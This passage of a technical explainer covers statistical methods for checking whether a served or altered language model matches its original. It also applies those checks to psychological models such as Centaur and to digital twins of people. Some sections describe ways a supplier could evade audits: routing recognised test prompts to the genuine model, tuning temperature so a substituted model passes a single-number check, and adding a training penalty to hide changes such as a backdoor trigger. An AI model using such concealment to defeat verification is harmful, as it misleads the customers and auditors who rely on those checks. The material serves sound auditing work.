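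The same pattern appears in a small language model. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) reports that quantising a model of 0.6 billion parameters from 16 bits to 8 changed 5.0% of its answers, but its accuracy only went from 49.6% to 49.5%. A copy with about 6 bits per weight scored 49.8%, slightly above the original, although it disagreed with the 8-bit copy on 15.8% of the questions. Accuracy dropped clearly only at 4 bits, to 36.8%.

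### Differences in probability

As Copy B showed, a copy can have the same most probable answers as the original but different probabilities. Suppose that for some question the original gives answer A with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3, while the copy gives them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The usual measure of such a difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y)),

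where P is the original's distribution, Q is the copy's, and the sum runs over all possible outputs y. Here it is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4), or about 0.022 nats, where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It isn't symmetric, since swapping the two systems gives a slightly different number.

A tester can also use the KL divergence to estimate how many replies it would take to tell the original from the copy. The divergence is the average amount that each reply from the original adds to the log odds that the replies came from the original rather than the copy. Someone who knew both distributions would need about ln 20/0.022, or roughly 140 replies, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the original. For the earlier question of 17 × 24, which the original answers correctly 45% of the time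 and Copy B 5% of the time, the divergence is 0.69 nats, so four or five replies would be enough.

A simpler measure is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For answers A and B, it is (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. If a hundred users asked the question, about ten more would get B from the copy than from the original.

Both measures rise and fall with the number of changed answers, and Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between KL divergence and flips on MMLU. The most detailed study of this relationship is *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026). Felicio made 802 altered copies of 19 open models by quantising them, removing weights or layers, or adding noise, then checked at each position in a text whether the copy's most probable next token (a word or word fragment) matched the original's.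 The share of positions where it differed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. A copy with an average total variation of 0.04 should therefore have a different most probable token at about 4% of positions.

This pattern holds across many positions but need not hold at any single one. In the example with answers A and B, total variation is 0.1 and the top choice stays the same. Felicio proves that the top choice can change only if total variation is at least half the gap in probability between the original's first and second choices. The gap here is 0.4, so total variation would have to reach 0.2.

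Two copies with the same average KL divergence from the original can change different numbers of choices. When a small disturbance doubles, the shift in each probability roughly doubles but the KL divergence roughly quadruples, so the number of changed choices grows roughly with the square root of the divergence. Suppose one copy has a divergence of 0.01 nats at each of 100 positions, while another has 0.1 nats at ten positions and none at the other ninety. Both average 0.01 nats, but the average square root is 0.1 for the first copy and about 0.03 for the second, so we would expect the first to change about three times as many choices.

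As a result, a published KL figure is hard to compare with one measured on other text. Felicio looked at pairs of copies whose rates of changed choices differed by at least 10%. When the two copies came from different models and texts, the one with the lower KL divergence had changed more choices in 11% of pairs, compared with 1% for total variation. When the model and text were the same, KL divergence almost always ranked the copies correctly.

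Neither measure indicates whether the changes are for the better. Felicio removed weights from a 4-billion-parameter model in two ways, with the same KL divergence and nearly the same rate of changed choices on school mathematics problems. One way lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while the other raised it by 4.8. Felicio tested mainly compressed models, so total variation and the rate of changed choices may not be nearly equal for fine-tuned or distilled copies.

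### Testing whether two sets of replies have the same source

Calculating either measure directly requires the output probabilities, which many suppliers don't reveal. A customer may have only the replies. To find out whether a supplier is really running the model it advertises, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a two-sample test. The tester chooses a set of prompts, collects several random replies to each from the original and from the supplier, and tests two hypotheses:

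- H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x in the set
- H₁: P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x) for at least one of them

P is the original's distribution of replies and Q the supplier's. Counting how often each reply occurs wouldn't work for long replies, since the same fifty-token paragraph may never appear twice even from one model. The tester needs a way to score partial similarity, which statisticians call a kernel, written k(y, y′). The test then uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gao and colleagues define for each prompt as

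MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where y and y′ are independent replies from the original, z and z′ are independent replies from the supplier, and E denotes an average. In words, it is the average similarity within each system's replies, added together, minus twice the average similarity between the two systems' replies. If both systems have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

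Gao and colleagues got the best results with the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. In the 17 × 24 example, if each number is one token, two replies from the original match with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, and two from Copy B with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. A reply from the original matches one from Copy B with probability 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.545. The MMD is therefore 0.505 + 0.905 − 2 × 0.545 = 0.32.

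With real samples, the estimate is rarely exactly zero, even for identical systems. The tester can pool all the replies, split them at random into two groups many times, and calculate the MMD for each split. If the original split gives a larger value than 95% of the random ones, the tester rejects H₀ at the 5% level.

Gao and colleagues tried this on altered versions of five models, using 25 prompts, each with a Wikipedia passage for the model to continue. Some versions were quantised, and others carried a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the median power was 77.4%, so the test detected a typical alteration about three times in four. It always detected 8-bit quantisation in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, but only 8% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter version, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

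They then audited 31 endpoints, each one company's service for one of four Llama models. In the summer of 2024, replies from 11 of the 31 differed detectably from those of the published weights. To avoid flagging harmless rounding, Gao and colleagues counted an endpoint as deviating only if it differed from the weights at both full and 16-bit precision. Some deviations were large. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was about as far from the published model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Most of these companies have probably changed their software in the more than two years since, but the method still works on any service that returns text.

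### Traces of training on something else

The paper's smaller experiment matters most for untested behaviour. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 1,000 programming examples at a low learning rate, then compared it with the original on the Wikipedia prompts. None of the examples involved continuing encyclopaedia articles, yet the test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through the data.

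Training on code can change a model's output on Wikipedia text because the model uses the same weights for both. In the matrix account, part of the change in behaviour lay outside the null space of a test on Wikipedia, so the tester could detect it by comparing distributions. A tester who finds even a small unexplained shift on familiar prompts therefore has a reason to ask the supplier what else has changed.

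This might help with the insecure-code model that has a trigger phrase. Even without the phrase, its distribution on ordinary questions might differ enough from the original's to show that someone had trained it further, although this would not reveal the trigger or what the model does when it appears. A supplier could make the change harder to detect on ordinary prompts by adding a training penalty for every departure from the original's replies to them. Fine-tuning on code moved the Wikipedia replies in this experiment, but other important changes might not.

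### What newer methods need from the supplier

A supplier who wants to hide a cheaper substitute can try to recognise test prompts and send them to the genuine model. Unusual prompts repeated many times are easier to recognise, so Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ask the supplier each question only once and use questions that ordinary users might ask.

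The tester runs the original locally and generates many replies to the same prompt. The tester scores each reply, including the supplier's, by how far down the original's list of likely next tokens its tokens appear, then ranks the supplier's reply among the local ones. If it scores higher than 37 of 100 local replies, its rank is 0.37. When both systems are the same, the ranks over many prompts spread evenly between 0 and 1, because the supplier's reply is one more draw from the same distribution. If the supplier's model tends to choose less likely tokens, the ranks bunch towards 1.

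Zhu and colleagues found this more powerful than the MMD test for the same number of requests to the supplier. The comparison doesn't count the replies generated locally, so the advantage is greatest when requests to the supplier are expensive or might attract attention. The method works only for models with published weights. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a variant that scores the supplier's reply directly under the claimed model, which avoids generating local replies for each prompt.

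Other methods detect whether a service has changed since an earlier date, without needing the model's weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that requests a single token many times and compares the average log-probabilities of the most likely candidates, so it works only if the service returns them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents B3IT, which needs only the sampled tokens. It uses prompts for which several tokens tie as the most likely. At the lowest temperature (the setting that controls randomness), the model should return only those tokens, so a different token suggests a change.

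Testers can run much more sensitive checks if the supplier cooperates. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) relies on a computer's random choices being reproducible. Most software picks the next token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. A tester who knows the random seed can run the original with the same random numbers and should get the same token almost every time. In the paper's experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched. Where the tokens differ, the tester measures how far the total for the supplier's token falls below the total for the expected one, and averages this gap over the text.

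This method, Token-DiFR, separated 4-bit versions from the originals almost perfectly after 300 tokens. At temperature zero there are no random numbers to share, so a tester can use Token-DiFR on any openly published model without the supplier's help. In a second method, Activation-DiFR, the supplier also sends a compressed record of the model's internal values, and two tokens were enough to separate the versions. This record shows that the text and the internal values are consistent, but not that the supplier sampled the text honestly.

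| Method | What the supplier provides | What the tester compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Flip count | Answers to the test questions | The original's answers and the correct ones |
| KL divergence or total variation | Output probabilities | The original's probabilities on the same text |
| Model Equality Testing | Several replies per prompt | Several replies per prompt from the original |
| Rank-based uniformity test | One reply per prompt | Many local replies, with their probabilities |
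| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of the first token | The same service's earlier log-probabilities |
| B3IT | Single tokens at the lowest temperature | The same service's earlier tokens |
| Token-DiFR | Replies with a known seed or at temperature zero | A trusted local run of the original |
| Activation-DiFR | Replies and compressed internal values | Internal values from a trusted local run |

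Karvonen and colleagues also showed that a supplier can easily satisfy a test based on one number. A simple check, which needs no seed, measures how improbable the supplier's tokens are on average under the original. They adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit model until this average matched the original's. The simple check then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the substitution.

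### Where distribution tests fall short

Comparing distributions can detect many more differences than comparing scores, but a kernel is also a projection, so it can miss some. Gao and colleagues prove that the Hamming kernel uses only the frequency of each token at each position. Suppose the school's tutor marks work with two-word replies. The original says "Yes, correct" half the time and "No, wrong" the other half. A faulty copy contradicts itself every time, saying "Yes, wrong" and "No, correct" equally often. Two replies from the same system match at both positions or at neither, so they share one token on average. A reply from the original and one from the copy always share exactly one. The MMD is therefore 1 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 0, so it doesn't distinguish the copy from the original.

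Some kernels can detect any difference in distribution, given enough replies. The simplest gives 1 if two replies are identical and 0 otherwise. But it usually needs an impractical number of replies for long texts, which is why the Hamming kernel did better in practice. Choosing a kernel means deciding which differences are worth detecting with a limited number of replies. Choosing the single score for the rank-based test involves the same decision, since two different replies can get the same score.

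A statistically significant difference may also be trivial. With enough replies, a tester could detect that an answer's probability had moved from 0.700 to 0.699, which no user would notice. Even the same weights can appear to be a different model. Karvonen and colleagues found that running one model in another software package changed its outputs about as much as one form of quantisation did. They let the user decide whether that is acceptable noise.

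These tests therefore work best when a supplier claims to run exactly the original. If the copy is openly a different model, such as Claude Opus 5.5 offered in place of Fable 5.1, a test of equality would almost certainly find a difference, and the customer would learn nothing about whether the replacement is good enough. It is better then to estimate the distance between the two systems and apply equivalence testing to it. The copy passes if the upper end of the confidence interval for the distance is below a tolerance set in advance. Someone still has to decide what distance is acceptable, and Felicio's two ways of removing weights show that equal distances can have very different consequences.

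A test that finds no difference is weak evidence that two models match. For example, the test detected one quantised model only 8% of the time. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantisation, yet all its endpoints passed the audit by Gao and colleagues. (Liang, a co-author, co-founded the company, as the paper discloses.) The quantisation may have been harmless, or its effects may have been too small for the test to detect at that sample size.

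Finally, each result applies only to the prompts sampled. In the same audit, Fireworks AI's service for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 passed on Wikipedia passages but failed on programming tasks and general instructions. A customer who tested only Wikipedia passages would have found nothing wrong. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same test to unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and warns that a pass should not be read as "certifying faithful serving". The code experiment shows that a change made for one purpose can affect outputs on unrelated prompts, but the Fireworks result shows that a tester can't rely on this.

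### The same answer by different actions

An agent that uses tools takes a series of steps before answering, so two agents can give identical answers on every tested input and still differ in the steps they took. Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, studied these steps by giving eight models the same tasks in up to 41 languages. In this comparison, the original could be an agent working in English, and the copy the same agent working in Hindi.

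The researchers recorded which of five tools the models called and in what order, without running the tools. When the task was not in English, the models often called a translation tool first. An agent might therefore answer a question directly when it is asked in English but translate it first when it is asked in Hindi, and reach the same answer both times. When told not to use English as an intermediate step, the models complied less than 1% of the time.

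Measuring such differences requires knowing how much the agent's actions vary when nothing has changed. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore ran every task twice in each language. For four large models set to always output the most probable next token, actions in different languages were 71–73% as similar as actions in two runs in the same language.

That figure overstates how similar the actions are. With only five tools, records of unrelated tasks agree more than half the time by chance, and correcting for this reduces the figure to roughly a fifth. The figure also averages over all tasks, whether or not the final answers agreed, so it isn't an estimate of how often different actions lead to the same answer.

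The repeated runs also prevented a misleading comparison between models. At a higher temperature, a model's two runs in the same language agreed less often, so the gap between languages looked smaller even though similarity across languages had hardly changed. Ranking the four models by that gap gave nearly opposite orders at the two temperatures.

A tester who compared only final answers could approve the Hindi version of an agent and later find that it costs more to run, because translation uses extra tokens. The Hindi version could also fail because of translation errors that no English test would reveal. The logs from the first test often already include the tool calls, so an extra translation step would be easy to find there.

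## Models of people that match on some measures and fail on others

When the original is a person, a tester can't learn its output distribution by asking the same question twenty times, because people remember their earlier answers. The record usually holds one answer per situation, so researchers check a model of a person in one of two ways. They measure how much probability the model gave to the choices the person actually made, or they have the model complete the whole experiment by itself and compare its results with people's. A model can do very well on the first check and badly on the second.

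### Predicting the next choice and generating a sequence

Suppose a subject chooses a hundred times between two slot machines, which psychologists call arms. Arm 1 pays out 80% of the time and arm 2 pays out 20%, but after trial 50 the rates swap without warning. The subject picks arm 1 on trials 1 to 53, realises it now pays out less often, and picks arm 2 on trials 54 to 100.

One model of this subject is the rule "repeat the last choice". Given the subject's real choice on each trial, it predicts the next one correctly 98 times out of 99, missing only trial 54. When it runs on its own previous choices instead, it starts on arm 1 and never switches. It then wins an average of 50 times in a hundred trials, while the subject's choices win about 78 times. The rule does not use rewards, although the experiment is meant to measure how people respond to them.

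In the prediction test, the subject's own choices correct the rule after its one mistake. By trial 55 the subject has moved to arm 2, so the rule predicts arm 2. When the model generates the sequence, which psychologists call an open-loop run, its own choices become its later inputs, and nothing corrects its mistakes. A model that gave the right probabilities after every possible history would pass both tests, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. But a prediction test covers only the histories that people produced, and the trial that matters most here counts for about 1% of the score.

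### Centaur's results

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a model of human choices. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on the records of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They rewrote each experiment as plain text, including the instructions, what the person saw and which key the person pressed. They then trained Centaur to predict each key press from the person's real earlier key presses.

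For each experiment, Binz and colleagues trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. They measured the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the person's actual choice, so a lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the untuned Llama 0.58, and a collection of specialised cognitive models 0.56. Since e^−0.44 is 0.64, Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

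Centaur also did well on experiments outside its training data. One had a familiar structure but a new story, with magic carpets instead of spaceships, and Centaur scored 0.51 against 0.61 for the best-suited cognitive model. In another, which had three slot machines instead of two, Centaur scored 0.42 against 0.98. On logic questions, which the researchers had deliberately kept out of the training data, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92. In all these tests, Centaur still received people's real histories.

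Binz and colleagues call open-loop runs a much stronger test, and they ran three. One was the horizon task, in which the participant makes four forced choices between two slot machines and then either one or six free choices. Exploring pays off more with six free choices, because the participant can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur averaged 54.12 points and people averaged 52.78, which were equivalent in a test with a three-point margin. Centaur also explored uncertain options about as much as people did.

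Another test was the two-step task, in which a first choice, say between two spaceships, leads to one of two planets, where a second choice may yield treasure. Some people repeat a first choice that ended well, which psychologists call model-free learning. Others use model-based learning, working out which spaceship usually goes to the better planet. Many people do some of each. Centaur's runs also ranged from purely model-free to purely model-based, with two peaks as in the human data. This is better evidence than a matching average, because a model of the average participant would produce only mixtures of the two. In the remaining test, a game of predicting other players, Centaur predicted human players far better than artificial ones, as people do.

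### Where Centaur's own choices diverge

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, also let Centaur generate whole sequences in three tasks, and found much less resemblance. The first was the slot-machine task with a swap after trial 50. Centaur predicted choices better than the untuned Llama did, but when each model played by itself, Llama switched arms more recognisably after the swap. Centaur moved only weakly to the other arm. In some runs it stayed on one arm to the end, like the repetition rule, and in others it chose each arm about half the time, as if at random.

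This is the paper's most striking result, but the comparison included no people. The choices to be predicted came from 32 runs of a Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard formula that updates an arm's value V after each reward r by V ← V + α(r − V). Here α was 0.5, so an arm's value halves whenever it gives no reward. People switch within several trials of such a swap, so a run that never switches is unlike a person. But the experiment doesn't measure how much Centaur differs from people, or show that Centaur predicts people better than Llama on this version of the task.

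The second task was the horizon task, with data from 31 people, six of whom served as the test set for prediction. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model. People explore more when they have six choices left and increasingly prefer the better machine, but Centaur did neither when it played by itself. Binz and colleagues had reported a match on this task. The two results are partly compatible, because the equivalence test compared only total points, and players can earn similar totals while exploring at different times. But Binz and colleagues also reported human-like exploration, which they measured with a fitted parameter, while Namazova and colleagues looked at the share of good choices on each trial. To settle that disagreement, someone would need to analyse the same runs both ways.

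The third was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. Participants sort cards by colour, shape or number, and must infer the current rule from feedback and notice when it changes. Compared with 75 of the 375 students in an existing dataset, Centaur more often stuck to a rule after feedback that it was wrong, and more often dropped a rule after feedback that it was right. A specialised four-parameter model did better at both prediction and generation, though it had the advantage of being fitted to the other 300 students.

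Centaur looks better when compared with ordinary language models. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and to agents running on three leading 2025 models. On 13 of the tasks, the agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's. A classifier that used only those scores ranked a random agent and a random person correctly 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. With features such as how often a participant switches after a loss, it ranked them correctly 88% of the time.

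On three tasks that Centaur could do as text, including a short card-sorting test, its average on such features was 0.44 standard deviations from people's. The three leading models were between 1.07 and 1.65 standard deviations away. Centaur had trained on one of the three tasks, the Iowa Gambling Task, which may have helped.

Rmus and colleagues then fine-tuned other models to match the human averages on these features directly. The distance fell to 0.22 on the tasks used for training. The training had little or no benefit on other tasks, where the distance was 0.66, slightly worse than the 0.62 of models that had only learned to imitate single choices.

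### What a good fit says about the mind

Some critics accept Centaur's predictions but object to what people infer from them. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) describe an "ascription fallacy", the mistake of concluding that a system works like a human because it behaves like one. Centaur was trained to match human choices, so they consider good agreement with those choices unsurprising and little evidence of how the model works.

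They support this with an experiment on the two-step task. Other language models, given a retrieved description of the task's structure but no special training on it, fitted human choices about as well as Centaur. Some of the differences weren't statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the fits are equal, and the experiment covers only one task. Still, if models without Centaur's training fit the choices nearly as well, Centaur's fit is poor evidence that its training produced a human-like mechanism.

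Binz, Centaur's lead author, readily agreed that the model does not yet point to a new theory of the mind (The New York Times, 2025). This criticism matters less to someone who only wants a stand-in for human participants because, as Namazova and colleagues note, a simulator can be useful without explaining anything, as long as it behaves like a person. For that purpose, criticisms of Centaur's behaviour are more damaging. O'Grady (2025) reported one such complaint in *Science*, that Centaur recalls far more digits than people do and gives superhuman reaction times.

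*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a reply. The team includes three of Centaur's authors and one of Namazova's co-authors. They accept that Centaur differs from people in some respects, and ask whether it can still help find theories that are true of people. Their program keeps two rival theories of how people choose between two products, given up to five ratings of differing reliability. In each round, it designs experiments for which the theories predict different choices, has Centaur make the choices, and rewrites whichever theory did worse.

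After 25 rounds, the researchers tested the two surviving theories on ten experiments with real people. The better one predicted the share of people choosing each product with a typical error of about 14 percentage points. The program's two starting theories were off by about 33 and 40 points, but they were easy to beat because neither accounts for the size of the differences between ratings. The theories that the same program had found by experimenting on people were harder to match, with an error of about 13 points. They had the advantage of coming from the same ten experiments, so the Centaur-based result is impressive.

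Jagadish and colleagues explain that a simulator has to get less right to help choose between two theories than to estimate a quantity. It only has to be right about the features of behaviour that the program uses to compare the theories and rewrite the weaker one. Errors in those features could still lead to theories that are true of Centaur but not of people, and the program's comparisons couldn't detect this. Jagadish and colleagues take the good results on human data as a sign that this didn't happen here. They also point out that their task avoids Centaur's known weaknesses, because it gives no feedback and each trial is independent of the last, so Centaur never has to react to the results of its own choices. The study shows that Centaur can be useful in one kind of experiment, but it doesn't address the finding that Centaur adapts poorly to a reversal.

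### Digital twins

Centaur models participants in general, whereas a digital twin models one person. The twin is a language model that receives that person's data, usually in its prompt, so that it answers as that person would. Companies sell digital twins for market research, and some researchers hope to survey them in place of the people. A twin can match its person in several senses. In an example with five people, each person rates an idea from 1 to 7, and three sets of twins predict the ratings.

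| | People | Flat twins | Shuffled twins | Shifted twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Cara | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Dev | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Eve | 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Average error | | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Correlation with people | | undefined | 0 | 1 |

The flat twins have the right average but show none of the disagreement between people. The shuffled twins have the right average and spread, so they would pass a test of their pooled answers, but they don't show who gave which answer. The shifted twins get the average wrong but put the five people in the right order. The flat twins have a smaller average error than the shuffled twins, so a model can look accurate about individuals by always answering near the middle of the scale.

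Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran the largest test of digital twins of real people. They had data from Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and preferences. They created each twin by putting a person's answers into GPT-4.1's prompt, then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the people and their twins. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the length of the scale, so the flat twins in the example would score 1 − 1.2/6 = 0.80.

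| What the answers were based on | Accuracy | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The model, with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All 500 or more answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The twins were 75% accurate, compared with 63% for random numbers. Adding hundreds of personal answers to the demographic facts did not significantly change accuracy. It did raise the correlation, but at 0.20 the twins account for only about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, the twins differed from the demographics-only versions by 13% of the scale and from the people they represented by 25%.

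An earlier study of more than 1,000 twins had reported a much higher correlation, but Peng and colleagues point out that it calculated the correlation across questions for each person. If nearly everyone agrees with some statements and rejects others, a twin can get a high correlation this way by matching the popular answers. A researcher who wants to predict who will buy a product needs the correlation across people.

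The twins also erred in consistent directions. They expressed more trust in other people than their human counterparts, accepted hiring by algorithm more readily and gave too many correct answers. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. The twins showed a strong effect of default options in a classic experiment but no such effect in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment. Validating twins on famous experiments may therefore overstate how well they match people.

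### How many people a twin can replace

The newest study of digital twins asks how many human participants they could save. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, use a method that combines twins with people. The researcher collects answers Y from n people, along with their twins' answers Ŷ, and answers from the twins of N other people. The estimate of the average human answer is

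θ̂ = (1/N) Σ λŶᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yⱼ − λŶⱼ),

where the first sum runs over the N extra twins, the second over the n people, and λ sets how much weight the twins get. The second term corrects the twins' average error. When N is very large, the first term has almost no sampling error, and the variance of the estimate is that of Y − λŶ divided by n. With the best choice of λ, this is σ²(1 − ρ²)/n, where σ² is the variance of people's answers and ρ is the correlation between people and their twins. The researcher therefore needs at least 1 − ρ² times as many people as before.

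For the shifted twins in the example, the correlation ρ is 1. One person's answer would show that the twins rate everything one point too high, and the researcher could then correct all of them. The shuffled twins have the right average and spread, but their ρ is 0, so using them would not reduce the number of people a survey needs. At the average correlation that Peng and colleagues found, 0.20, a survey that needs 1,000 people without twins would still need 960 with them.

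Wang and colleagues applied this to 12 classic experiments, each comparing two conditions, using GPT-4.1-mini twins built from the same dataset. For an experimental effect, the relevant correlation between people and their twins is the one within each condition. In the framing experiment, which tests whether wording changes a decision, the effect was fairly similar in people (0.76 standard deviations) and twins (0.94), but the correlation was 0.003. The highest correlation, 0.26, was in the Proportion Dominance experiment, where the twins' effect had the opposite sign to people's.

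They then tested whether twins could make up for the missing participants in a study that had recruited only 90% of the people it needed. That requires a correlation of about √0.1, or 0.32, and none of the 12 experiments reached it. In 500 simulated repetitions of each experiment at its full size, the twins never made up the shortfall. With a target of only 128 people, they sometimes seemed to (in 18% of repetitions for Proportion Dominance), but only when a small sample happened to overstate the correlation.

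Personal data may have little to do with classic decision experiments, and GPT-4.1-mini may be too old and small. Wang and colleagues therefore added a study of how much Democrats and Republicans exaggerate each other's prejudice, where a person's party obviously matters, and tried six models. Newer models came closer to the human averages. The mean deviation fell from 44.8 points with GPT-4.1-mini to 23.3 with GPT-5.4, though the human gaps they had to reproduce were only 24 to 38 points. The correlation rose only from 0.19 to 0.22, and it fell slightly for the Qwen models. The best model would have reduced the variance by 6.9%. Longer personal descriptions helped some models and made others worse.

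### Uses that survive

The best-supported use of Centaur relies only on its predictions of choices that real people made. Binz and colleagues had data from fewer than 100 people choosing between two products that four experts had rated. A language model generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert's rating to break ties. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule did not. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A revised rule that weighed both considerations fitted the data as well as Centaur did. Centaur's faults in open-loop runs don't affect this use, because the new rule must fit the choices people made.

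Simulated choices can also help researchers search for theories, as in the experiment with the two products. Jagadish and colleagues recommend using them while the rival theories make clearly different predictions and the task resembles Centaur's training data. Once either condition no longer holds, researchers should collect choices from people instead, and they have to test the winning theory against people's choices.

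Digital twins may be good enough for a rough pilot. According to Peng and colleagues, the error in the twins' group averages is similar to the error from asking about ten people. Asking more people would reduce the error, but adding more twins doesn't help, because most of their error is bias. The twins can also get the direction of an effect wrong, as they did in four of Wang and colleagues' 12 experiments. Combining twins with human answers by the formula above avoids the bias, but at present it only slightly reduces the number of participants needed.

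Researchers can't yet rely on either kind of model to decide how many participants a study needs, one of the uses Binz and colleagues suggest for Centaur. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. In an experiment on whether people neglect base rates, Wang and colleagues found an effect of 0.85 standard deviations in people and 3.85 in twins, so a researcher who relied on the twins would recruit about a twentieth of the people she needed. For anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences people's estimates, the effects were 0.93 in people and 0.12 in twins, so she would recruit about 60 times as many people as she needed.

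## Finding differences outside the test suite

Namazova and colleagues found Centaur's weakness with an experiment in which the better slot machine suddenly becomes the worse one. A tester who doesn't know where a copy might differ can still extend the test suite. Drawing new tests at random lets the tester put an upper limit on how common the differences are. Selecting the existing tests that overlap least saves effort, but can't reveal a difference that the existing tests don't measure. Searching for inputs that make the two systems respond differently can prove that a difference exists, but usually can't show that there is none.

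### Drawing test families at random

Suppose the school lists 500 kinds of situation that its tutor meets, such as a long division problem, a message in Welsh, or a pupil who insists on a wrong answer. It could write a test family (a group of tests aimed at one trait or one kind of situation) for each kind, but writing all 500 would take too long. Instead, the school draws 20 kinds at random and writes test families only for those. The copy matches the original within the tolerance on all 20.

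If a share p of the 500 families would show a mismatch, the chance of drawing 20 that all match is at most (1 − p)²⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. So the school can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 13.9% of the families would show a mismatch, which could still be as many as 69 of the 500.

If none of n families shows a mismatch, the 95% upper confidence limit on the mismatch rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large. The limit falls below 5% with 59 families and below 1% with 299.

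The same formula applies to single inputs. If the school draws 3,000 of its pupils' messages at random and the two systems never disagree, the rate of disagreement is below about 0.1%. That could still mean about 1,000 disagreements in a million messages, which would be serious if the copy were giving out pupils' addresses but would hardly matter if only the phrasing differed.

These limits assume that the tests detect every mismatch. If the tests for a family detect only 80% of real mismatches, the limit for 20 families rises from 13.9% to 17.4%. The limits also assume that the draws are independent. The school learns much less from three thousand messages by the same thirty pupils than from three thousand by different pupils, because if one of the thirty never gets upset, none of that pupil's hundred messages can show how the copy treats upset pupils.

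If one of the 20 families shows a mismatch, the limit becomes 21.6%. If the supplier then repairs the copy on that family and reports 20 matches out of 20, the formula no longer applies, because the repaired copy was fitted to the sample. The school needs to draw a new sample.

The calculation doesn't work for hand-picked families. Suppose that 100 of the 500 kinds of situation involve upset or insistent pupils, and that the copy differs from the original in all of them. A mathematics teacher who picks 20 families from the other 400 will see 20 matches every time. The formula would give an upper limit of 13.9% for the share of mismatches, but the true share is 20%. A school has good reason to test the situations it worries about most, but only the randomly drawn families count towards n.

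### Deciding what to draw from

The idea of a universe of tests comes from generalisability theory, which Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963) developed for psychological testing. Shavelson and Webb (1981) identify the 1963 paper as the first on the subject in their review of the field, *Generalizability Theory*. Cronbach and his co-authors asked how well one can generalise from an observation to a universe of observations that would have served equally well, whereas psychologists had usually thought of reliability as a property of the test. A person's universe score is their average score over all the observations in that universe.

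*Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a course from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, describes the universe as all the measurement conditions that the researcher considers admissible. According to *CASMA Research Report 1* (2021), the investigator also defines its facets, which are the ways those conditions vary, such as the question, the judge or the day. The school's list of 500 situations is a universe in this sense. If the list omits requests for a classmate's address, the limit of 13.9% doesn't cover them.

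A first study estimates how much scores vary along each facet, and a second uses the estimates to plan a better test. In the simplest case, the score of system s on test i is

X = μ + ν_s + ν_i + ν_si,

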